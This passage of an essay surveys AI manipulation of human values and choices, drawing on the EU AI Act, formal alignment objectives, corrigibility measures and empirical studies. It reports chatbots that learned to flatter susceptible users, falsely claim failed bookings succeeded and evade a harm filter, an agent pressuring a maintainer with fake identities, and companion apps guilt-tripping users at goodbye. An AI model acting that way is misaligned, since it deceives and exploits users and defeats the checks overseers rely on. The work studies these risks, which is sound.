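The first condition concerns the process. The second resembles Turner's comparison because a court has to ask what people would otherwise have decided, but it covers only the decision they faced, not the other goals they might have had. The article contains no test of whether people endorse the result. It also doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so an open guilt trip could meet the first condition.

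The harm condition excludes many cases. The health assistant deceived a man into a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, but it did him no significant harm, so this article doesn't forbid the lie. The case of the blue shoes is probably too trivial, though consumer law might apply to it. Half an hour of lost sleep is trivial too, but according to the recital, harms can accumulate over time, and a year of bad nights might be enough.

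The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the article, though they don't bind the courts. They give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort, but the Commission doesn't consider significant harm likely, so on its reading the ban doesn't apply. Kenton and colleagues would still want to know about the chatbot. The guidelines also say that the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended it. So training incentives can matter in practice, although the article doesn't mention them.

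The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers harmful manipulation at an earlier stage. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply the following month. Under its safety chapter, which concerns the most advanced models, signatories must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

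The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means can be deception, personalised targeting or persuasion. The Code is particularly concerned about influence that people can't reasonably detect, but it also covers influence they can. Developers therefore have to consider how persuasive a model could be before anyone has shown that it harmed a particular person. The Code is mainly concerned with cases like a model that could shift the beliefs of millions of voters, even largely through persuasion, rather than an app that keeps one woman up at night.

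## Can endorsement be trusted if the AI can change what people endorse?

An AI that can change a person's values can also change what she approves of. If someone asks her whether she minds the change, her answer may itself result from the AI's influence. For example, a recommender system might turn a keen reader into someone who prefers short videos, and she might sincerely say that it did her a favour.

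Giving her more time to think doesn't solve this, because she would be thinking with the new values. The AI may also have changed how she thinks. For example, someone who talks every decision through with an assistant will probably ask the assistant whether she relies on it too much. Of the four endorsement tests, approval afterwards is the most vulnerable to this problem, but knowing all the facts wouldn't restore her old values either. Consent beforehand avoids the problem but requires her to judge values she doesn't have yet.

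### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

Suppose a woman reads in the evenings if nobody interferes. By her present values, an evening of reading is worth 10 and an evening of scrolling through videos is worth 3. An AI could influence her to scroll instead, and the influence would also change her values. By her new values, scrolling is worth 12 and reading is worth 5.

| | Evening of reading | Evening of scrolling |
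|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 10 | 3 |
| By her new values | 5 | 12 |

She rejects the influence if we ask her now, since 3 is less than 10, but approves of it if we ask her afterwards, since 12 is more than 5. Neither answer contains an error of fact or logic.

Most people would side with the reader, but they would side with the woman she becomes if a music education replaced the scrolling and every number stayed the same. At first she finds string quartets dull, so an evening of them is worth 3 to her. After a year of lessons it is worth 12, and she wouldn't go back to spending every evening with a novel. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students like her in *Aspiration* (2018). They take a music class to acquire a value that they can't yet fully appreciate, so they can't completely justify the class by what they value now.

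The scrolling and the music have identical scores, so a rule based only on the scores must either accept both or reject both.

Freezing her present values would rule out both. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two philosophers against freezing values. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand, so holding someone to her current values may keep her from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value.

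In the example, if nobody influences the woman, her present and future selves both value her evenings at 10. If the AI influences her, her present self values them at 3 and her future self at 12. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.5, so she should refuse. If her present self has only a fifth of the weight, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.2, so she should accept. She should accept whenever her present self's weight is below 2/9. Pettigrew's approach lets her use different weights in different cases, but then she needs a reason to trust the music lover more than the scroller, which she can't get from the scores.

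### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a formal model. The usual model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects a person's evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for a step is

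R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the old state of the world, a is the AI's action and s′ is the new state. The AI's action can change θ as well as s. A person in one cognitive state can also score things that happen while she is in another, so the reader can say what she thinks of the evenings she would spend as a scroller. If no single policy for the AI is best by all the reward functions that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

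Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before the AI influences him, Bob gives a score of 10 to each step in which it does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him the theories. Afterward, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to more theories. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will leave him alone if it plans one or two steps ahead. Over three steps, influencing him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so an AI that plans three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

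The woman's evenings work the same way, but more slowly. Suppose the first evening of scrolling changes her values, so she scores it at 3 and each later one at 12. Over four evenings, her scores total 39 with the AI's influence and 40 without it. Over five, they total 51 and 50. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases with one irreversible change of values. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the person's average score afterward can exceed the best average she could have without it.

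They compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI. The table applies each to the woman, assuming her values would stay the same without the AI.

| Objective | How the AI scores her evenings | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values she has each evening | Influences her if it plans at least five evenings ahead |
| Final reward | By the values she has at the end | Influences her, even if it plans for a single evening |
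| Initial reward | By the values she starts with | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the values she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but it mustn't alter how her values develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | By her current values, one evening at a time | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
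| ParetoUD | By every set of values she could come to have; none may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves her alone |

The table is the same for scrolling and for music, so the AIs would either give her both the videos and the music education or withhold both. The only exception is privileged reward, which can separate the two cases only if the designers already know which values to favour in each.

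Carroll and colleagues find further problems with most of the cautious objectives. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his values, an AI that uses initial reward will keep him that way. If he recovered, it would convert him again. Asking him about his values every month might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

An AI that uses initial reward can also change people's values. Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but has never started, and he would hate the life. An AI that judges everything by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores each step at −10. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because it uses the values he would have had without the AI, and he would have kept his ambition. Myopic reward avoids slow attempts to change people, but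 it allows influence that is rewarded immediately, such as a misleading headline that gets a click and later leaves the reader disillusioned.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, resembles Turner's non-obstruction, but the set of values it considers contains those that the AI's influence could give a person. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that no other beats. ParetoUD rules out an action if the person would object to it under even one of those sets of values, so in Bob's case the AI can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI cannot help a person in a way that all of their possible selves would accept, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

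The failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail, and the examples are simplified, with invented scores. But Carroll and colleagues also give a broader argument. In their example, Diana is scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she's tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once she's energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. Bob's scores are exactly the same, so if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no general formula that uses only these scores can get both cases right.

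Having Bob score the theories far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the pleasure he would later take in them, wouldn't solve the problem. If his present self may exaggerate to outweigh his later self, his later self may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

A better reply is that the model leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, though they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. They also point out that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about changing from one set of values to another. The woman may find quartets dull and still want to become someone who loves them, but have no wish to become someone who scrolls. Frankfurt described such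 desires about desires, and adding them to the model would separate many ordinary cases. It wouldn't help with someone who has never thought about music, or whose wish to become a different person came from the AI.

### When an assistant holds a person's values in place

An AI can also make later approval unreliable by preventing a change. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model people whose assistants learn their values and then reinforce them. They represent a person's values as a position V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would suit her present circumstances as E. At each step, experience moves her towards E and the assistant pulls her towards M:

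change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

Here w is how fast she learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant's influence ties her to its picture of her. The assistant updates M towards V at a rate λ. The full model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she and the assistant both start at 0, and her circumstances change so that E is 1. She learns at a rate of 0.1, and the assistant pulls at a strength of 0.3. If the assistant never updates its picture of her, she stops moving when 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.3 × V, which gives V = 0.25, only a quarter of the way to E. If the assistant does update, she eventually reaches 1, but more slowly than she would have alone.

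In this model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches the values they hold. Usage can therefore stay high even as both the picture and the values become a worse fit for the world, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. A survey of such users would probably find them satisfied, and repeated surveys of their opinions would show no suspicious change, because the assistant's effect is to keep those opinions nearly fixed.

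The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show how often this happens. It also treats E as the best position. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making an ethical claim and that people are sometimes morally obliged to resist what their society rewards. For someone who works in a corrupt office, an assistant that holds her to her old values might be the better influence.

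### Comparing the person with an AI that does nothing

Max Harms, who with Potham proposed training AIs to empower a designated principal, tried in 2024 to write down a measure of corrigibility that penalises changes to the principal's values. His formula is

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy and π₀ is a policy of doing nothing. Empowerment is how much more the principal's values can shape the world through her actions under π than under π₀. P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the sets of values she might have if the AI follows π, and sim measures how similar two such distributions are, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they are identical.

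Harms added the similarity term because an AI that cared only about empowerment would brainwash the principal if replacing her values made her more powerful. He didn't know how much empowerment would make up for a change in her values, so he multiplied the two terms, which makes the score high only when both are high.

Suppose that if the AI does nothing, there is a 90% chance that a woman goes on thinking it is fine to eat meat and a 10% chance that she changes her mind. The AI teaches her a course on ethics, after which the chances are 50% each. Harms suggested measuring similarity as e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

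D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

The similarity is then 0.6, so the AI loses 40% of its score for teaching the course. An AI that produced the same 50–50 split by showing her faked films of slaughterhouses would also lose 40%, because the formula measures only how much her values changed.

Harms saw this problem. He wrote that the measure would discourage an AI from helping people change in ways they want on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy, but that he didn't know of a better one. A commenter quoted this and added that the measure would stop the AI from defending people against other manipulators. Suppose a cult would recruit the woman if the AI did nothing. An AI that keeps the cult away would lose points, because her values would differ from those she would have had as a recruit.

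Harms agreed, and thought the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't give her general tools for protecting herself, since those would also protect her from the cult. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on the cult's behalf, to bring her values back to what they would otherwise have been. He had found a similar fault when he extended the measure over time. If an AI did nothing for long, its owner would probably switch it off and build another. If the new AI would then have changed the owner's values, the existing AI has a reason to make those changes itself. As in the dispute over the baseline for non-obstruction, the verdict depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

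His main fix was to shorten the comparison. He imagined an AI with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for any given minute. It would compare the principal's values now with what they would be if it had just frozen for that minute. A minute's inaction makes little difference to what a cult achieves over months, so the AI could build her a fortress if she asked for one. This probably makes the ethics course acceptable too, since one minute of it changes very little. But one minute of a slow brainwashing campaign also changes very little, so the shorter comparison seems to give up much of the protection the similarity term was meant to provide.

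Another commenter suggested that each instruction could permit the AI a normal amount of influence. If someone asked to learn philosophy, the AI could affect their views about as much as philosophy teaching typically does, and it should ask if it expected to have much more or less effect. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might accept resources from a propagandist in return for pushing the student towards the propagandist's views, while still staying within the limit.

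The commenters also asked whose wishes the AI should follow when a person wants to change. In Harms's example, Max wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks the AI should follow Max's instructions rather than act on his wish, even if Max's mistrust is unjustified. Harms has since added a warning that the formula is critically flawed. He would rather train AIs on carefully chosen examples, starting with a few familiar tasks where people agree about what manipulation would look like. Outside those tasks, he would train them to be passive.

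### Does an AI have to know what people value?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has argued that an AI can't fully avoid manipulating people unless it knows what they value, because a capable AI can predict the effect of whatever it says. Suppose a man asks whether he should take up the cello at fifty, and the AI knows he'll say no if it starts with the cost of lessons and yes if it starts with a recording. Both answers are true, and saying nothing would also affect what he does. To tell which answer informs him and which steers him, the AI has to know what matters to him, and perhaps which changes in him would count as growth.

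The commenter who raised the cult problem also concluded from Harms's difficulties that an AI can't tell when it is manipulating people unless it understands their values. This weakened the appeal of corrigibility, which had seemed attractive because it might spare designers the work of understanding human values. Harms conceded that under his formula a machine would need at least a rough understanding of those values, but he still thought corrigibility had an advantage because designers wouldn't have to supply that understanding in advance.

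An AI also can't infer people's values from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and irrationality. If a woman scrolls until two in the morning, she may love scrolling and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to sleep and be bad at stopping. In principle, she might even hate scrolling and always choose what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one. To choose between explanations, an observer has to add assumptions, for instance that swearing at her phone is probably a sign of regret.

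But people do make such assumptions, and they often agree on them. A good doctor can explain a diagnosis without a complete theory of her patient's values, and she knows not to pressure the patient with an invented deadline. Armstrong's argument rules out a guarantee that an AI never manipulates anyone in any way, but it gives less reason to think that designers can't prevent the crudest forms of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem of changing selves.

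A designer might hope to settle the hard cases by asking what people would value under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and were more the people they wished to be. If such idealised values existed, a designer could use them to overrule both the reader and the scroller.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation can settle what a person should value. A person could be idealised by reading alone for a thousand years, arguing with copies of herself, or having her intelligence enhanced, and these methods might leave her with quite different values. Choosing between these methods requires some view of what matters. An idealised self might also become so strange that the original person would have no reason to defer to it. Carlsmith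 suspects that people sometimes have to decide what to value, because their ideal selves hold no answer for them to discover.

This matters more if an AI runs the idealisation. Suppose it gives the woman a year of accurate lectures. If it starts with neuroscience, she may come to see all pleasures as equal and feel at ease with the videos. If it starts with novels about wasted lives, she may give them up for good. She could be fully informed and unhurried after either course. The AI would have chosen her considered values by choosing the order of the lectures, and if Carlsmith is right, there may be no further fact about which order led to her real values.

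### Judging the change by its process

Nora Ammann has written about what she calls the problem of legitimate value change. Human values are malleable, and people would not want an AI either to fix them in place or to mould them freely. She holds that whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produced it, and in particular on how that process affects the person's ability to direct her own development. This test does not require either her old values or her new ones to be correct.

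This explains why the music and the scrolling seem so different even though their scores are the same. A music student usually knows that the lessons will change her taste. She can ask her teacher why a passage matters, compare his opinion with other people's, and stop going. The lessons also make her a better judge of music and of her teacher. The video app tests thousands of clips to find what keeps her watching, doesn't notify her that her taste is shifting, and works best when she's too tired to stop.

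If the process is what matters, changing it should change our verdict, and it seems to. Suppose the music teacher mocks the woman's novels, discourages her from seeing friends who don't like Brahms, and tells her that only stupid people quit. She may come to love music just as much, and her scores would still be 3 and 12, but most people would now object. Suppose instead that her brother shows her some of his favourite videos, explains what he likes about them, and doesn't mind whether she watches others. If she ends up preferring them to novels, it's hard to say anyone has wronged her.

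*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgments shift over time and reaches a related conclusion about training AIs on those judgments. Some shifts reflect better-formed preferences, which an AI should follow, and others are noise, which it should ignore. Developers have technical methods for each case, but they need to understand what caused a shift to choose between them.

Asking about the process still requires someone to judge which processes leave a person in charge of her own development, and that reopens the disputes about hidden influence, faulty mental states and indifference to reasons. Children are a hard case because they can't yet direct their own development and their parents have to shape it. Armstrong could add that a list of good processes is itself a statement of human values. That's true, but the list is much shorter than one of everything a person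 cares about, and people who disagree about whether opera is better than videos can still agree that the teacher shouldn't isolate his student.

A test for manipulation can also rely on endorsement indirectly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses written rules to decide when an AI has distorted a user's values. The rules don't count a change as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her. Reflection and integration are part of how her view changes, but the feeling of authenticity is a form of later approval, and a sufficiently skilled manipulator could produce it.

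An AI might also persuade people that its methods are fine. This is easier to guard against than a change in what they value, because other people can inspect the methods. Before the lessons begin, the woman can write down which methods she would object to. Afterwards, someone the AI has never influenced can compare her list with a record of what the AI did, without having to decide whether she was right to come to love string quartets.

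## Must manipulation be intended, or is a training incentive enough?

A record of a conversation can show that an AI companion made a woman feel guilty for saying goodnight, but not why it did so. A product manager may have asked for such messages, or nobody did and training favoured them because guilty users stay longer. In the second case, philosophers disagree about whether anyone or anything has manipulated her.

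### Manipulation with and without an aim

Many philosophers hold that a manipulator must have an aim. Noggle says the manipulator must intend the victim to make a mistake, and Susser and colleagues require the hidden influence to be intentional. Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite in their 2023 survey, requires only that the manipulator want to achieve something and be reckless about how. The manipulator needn't realise that the method is manipulative.

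Requiring intent separates purposeful influence from accidents. But Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that this works badly when an AI decides what people see, because the intention is missing or hard to find. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the invented example of an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will like. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks, and it ends up showing all sorts of Americans extremist videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others are disgusted but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this, so he wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, but the viewers still seem to have been manipulated.

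Defining manipulation without intention, as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, covers far too much. In another example from the same post, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger didn't manipulate him.

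To solve this, the post adds a condition about why the influence exists. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's face also affects Daniel, but that effect is not why the stranger has that face. Klenk makes much the same distinction by asking what an influence is for.

Biologists say that cuckoo chicks manipulate the warblers that feed them, even though the chicks probably have no intentions regarding the warblers. A chick begs as it does partly because such begging got earlier cuckoos fed. Someone who insists that manipulation requires intent can reply that the biologists are using a metaphor. If so, the dispute is partly about how to use a word, but how we settle it still affects whom we blame and what testers look for.

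### Who is responsible

If manipulation requires an aim, nobody manipulated the Instagram viewers. The engineer may still have been careless, but that is a different and perhaps weaker complaint. He can no longer plead ignorance if a colleague shows him what the algorithm has been recommending and he leaves it running because the advertisers are happy. He still didn't set out to manipulate anyone, but he is now knowingly profiting from those recommendations, and most people would judge him almost as harshly as if he had intended the manipulation.

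If manipulation doesn't require intent, the algorithm itself is the manipulator. Nobody can fine an algorithm, so the Cardiff post places the duty of precaution on the companies that release such systems, whatever their engineers intended. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse its designers.

The law is inconsistent on whether manipulation must be intended. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They also cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who found that most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, although courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. When an advertiser's software writes a different message for every customer, there may be no evidence of intent, and the advertiser may not be able to recover what each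 customer saw.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest that courts could treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without treating the AI as a person. They apply the idea to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. Humans would remain responsible, and a claim would not have to fail just because no human had the required intent.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed AI agents. One company may supply an agent's underlying model, another the software that directs it, and others its plug-ins, so after an incident it is hard to say who controlled the decision that caused it. The report recommends counting manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as breaches even if the agent completes its task and violates no security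 rule.

### How training can produce manipulation

An operator who wants guilt-inducing goodbyes can instruct the model to write them, but a training incentive can produce them without any such instruction. This can happen when the system's reward depends on how a person responds, for instance by clicking, staying or pressing a thumbs-up button. Some outputs make these responses more likely without doing the person any good, and training makes the outputs that earn more reward more frequent.

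Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot about plans that are bad for them. Frank answers get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and flattering ones 80%. At first the chatbot flatters people 5% of the time. Each round of training changes how common each kind of answer is in proportion to its approval rate, so the ratio of flattering to frank answers grows by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The chatbot flatters 48% of the time after 10 rounds and 94% after 20. Real training methods are more complicated, but they too can increase flattery even if nobody wants it and the chatbot has no concept of flattery.

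A system that plans further ahead may gain more by changing people. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues saw signs that YouTube, Meta and other platforms were considering a switch to long-term metrics. Such metrics were originally meant partly to reduce clickbait, but they could encourage slower forms of manipulation. Even a system that plans only one step ahead can drift the same way if its engineers keep whichever version retains the most users.

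Language models can also learn to manipulate without any reward from users. They learn by imitating human writing, and novels and the internet contain many examples of people manipulating one another.

An agent may also influence people to complete its task. Suppose someone asks an agent to get a document approved, and one reviewer is holding it up. An agent that plans well may work out that frightening the reviewer would help, even if no operator wanted this and the agent was never rewarded for frightening people. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

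Manipulation can come from an instruction, a training reward or the agent's own reasoning, and these origins call for different remedies. A company can delete an instruction or change a reward that favours longer chats. Neither step would stop an agent from working out for itself that pressure is useful, since almost any task that depends on other people gives it a reason to influence them.

### What a tester would have to find

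Researchers have proposed tests for intent that don't require consciousness. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends an action if it takes the action, could have done something else, and had no better option given its goals and beliefs about the world. This test is hard to apply to language models because the tester has to know those goals and beliefs, and models don't store either in a form that people can easily read.

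Another approach is to change what works on the person and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a companion app makes a user feel guilty, and she stops responding to guilt. If the app switches to teasing her with a secret, then returns to guilt when she loses interest in secrets, it seems to be pursuing her attention rather than just repeating a learned phrase.

Someone who thinks a training incentive is enough can use a simpler test, comparing a model before and after training or comparing two copies trained on different rewards. If guilt trips become more common only when training rewards longer chats, the reward explains the increase. Both comparisons require control over the training, which outsiders rarely have, so most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated people.

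### Simulated recommenders

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users choose from the items a recommender offers, and their tastes gradually shift towards those they expect to be easy to satisfy. Users choose more predictably at certain points on the circle, so a recommender gets more engagement if it moves them there.

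The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. They trained a third to maximise longer-term engagement while also offering things that users would have liked with their original tastes and with the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices, scored by original tastes | Same choices, scored by natural tastes |
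|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added goals | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored highest on the usual commercial measure. It did so by moving users far from where they started and crowding them into one region of the circle, where they chose things that would originally have been worthless to them. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement moved users the same way, but less far.

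The third recommender mostly avoided this, which is unsurprising because its training rewarded it for doing so. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the unrestricted planner's. More usefully, the method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of the users, learned from 7,500 recorded histories of ten choices each, instead of on the simulated users. A company could therefore, in principle, look for such effects before exposing real people to them. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a planner would benefit from changing people's tastes, so we can't tell from the simulation how often real recommenders do this.

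### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Two years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found similar incentives in chatbots. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

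In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted approval for things like drug use or violence. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It also advised people who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, and answered political questions.

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage the drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of smoking, and agree with extreme political opinions. The same pattern appeared in models from a different family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

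At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% gave better ratings to sound advice. The model learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and to treat nearly everyone else properly. In one demonstration, the trained model treated two patients differently when their descriptions differed only in character traits. It also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't say outright that they were gullible.

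Suppose that 98% of users approve of frank advice 60% of the time and of flattery 40% of the time, while the other 2% approve of frank advice 30% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. A chatbot that is frank with everyone gets 59.4% approval, and one that flatters everyone gets 41%. A chatbot that flatters only the susceptible 2% gets 60.6%. Training for approval therefore rewards identifying and flattering these users, even though doing so raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points.

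Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what fools raters in general, but not what would work on a particular person, such as a lonely man who has just told it about his divorce.

### Safeguards that missed or moved the problem

One safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might think the safeguard had worked.

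The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful, and a user might well think it was thoughtful.

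If the chatbot had made that switch during a conversation, it would look like the adaptation that testers associate with intent. Instead, the switch developed during training, as the chatbot produced many answers and the training process reinforced those that got past the filter and pleased the user. The result for the traveller is much the same, but a tester who examined only the finished chatbot might find no plan to deceive anyone.

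The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. There, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often justified deceiving users as being for their own good. This looks like evidence of a manipulative aim, but Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent. Training had distorted the model's reasoning to favour whatever earned reward, sometimes to the point of misreading the user's situation, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

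Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the targeting either. The model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users scored about the same as it had before training. To detect this, a tester would have had to test it with the kind of user it had learned to exploit.

The users were all simulated, and they made some unrealistic choices, particularly in the conversations about trying something harmful. The models are also small and old by today's standards. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make such manipulation more effective, but when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much. They cite another study from the same period, in which training on real people's ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. Users of real chatbots have also tended to give higher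 ratings to conversations that could disempower them, though such ratings don't show what a company used in training.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a product used by the public. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

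*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Besides the ratings, OpenAI pointed to the update's changes to how the model handled memory and newer data (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't describe an experiment that separates the causes.

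According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy, but some human testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in trials had responded well. Those trials measured much the same thing that the new reward encouraged, so they were a poor check on whether the reward had gone wrong.

An OpenAI model encouraged users' anger, though there is no sign that anybody at the company wanted it to. The company had to fix the training whether or not this was manipulation. If manipulation requires an aim, the behaviour was a product defect, but if a training incentive is enough, some of the model's replies were probably manipulative, at least where flattery led people to act against their own judgement.

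### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companies that sell AI companions have a more direct interest in how long people stay, because many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half did in the longest conversations. An app can therefore take a farewell as a sign that an engaged user is about to leave.

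The researchers then tested six of the most downloaded companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a human user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative tactic. Some replies guilt-tripped the user for leaving so early, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described physically holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This is good evidence that the tactics work against what users want at that moment, and it comes from real people, unlike the evidence on training from Williams and colleagues.

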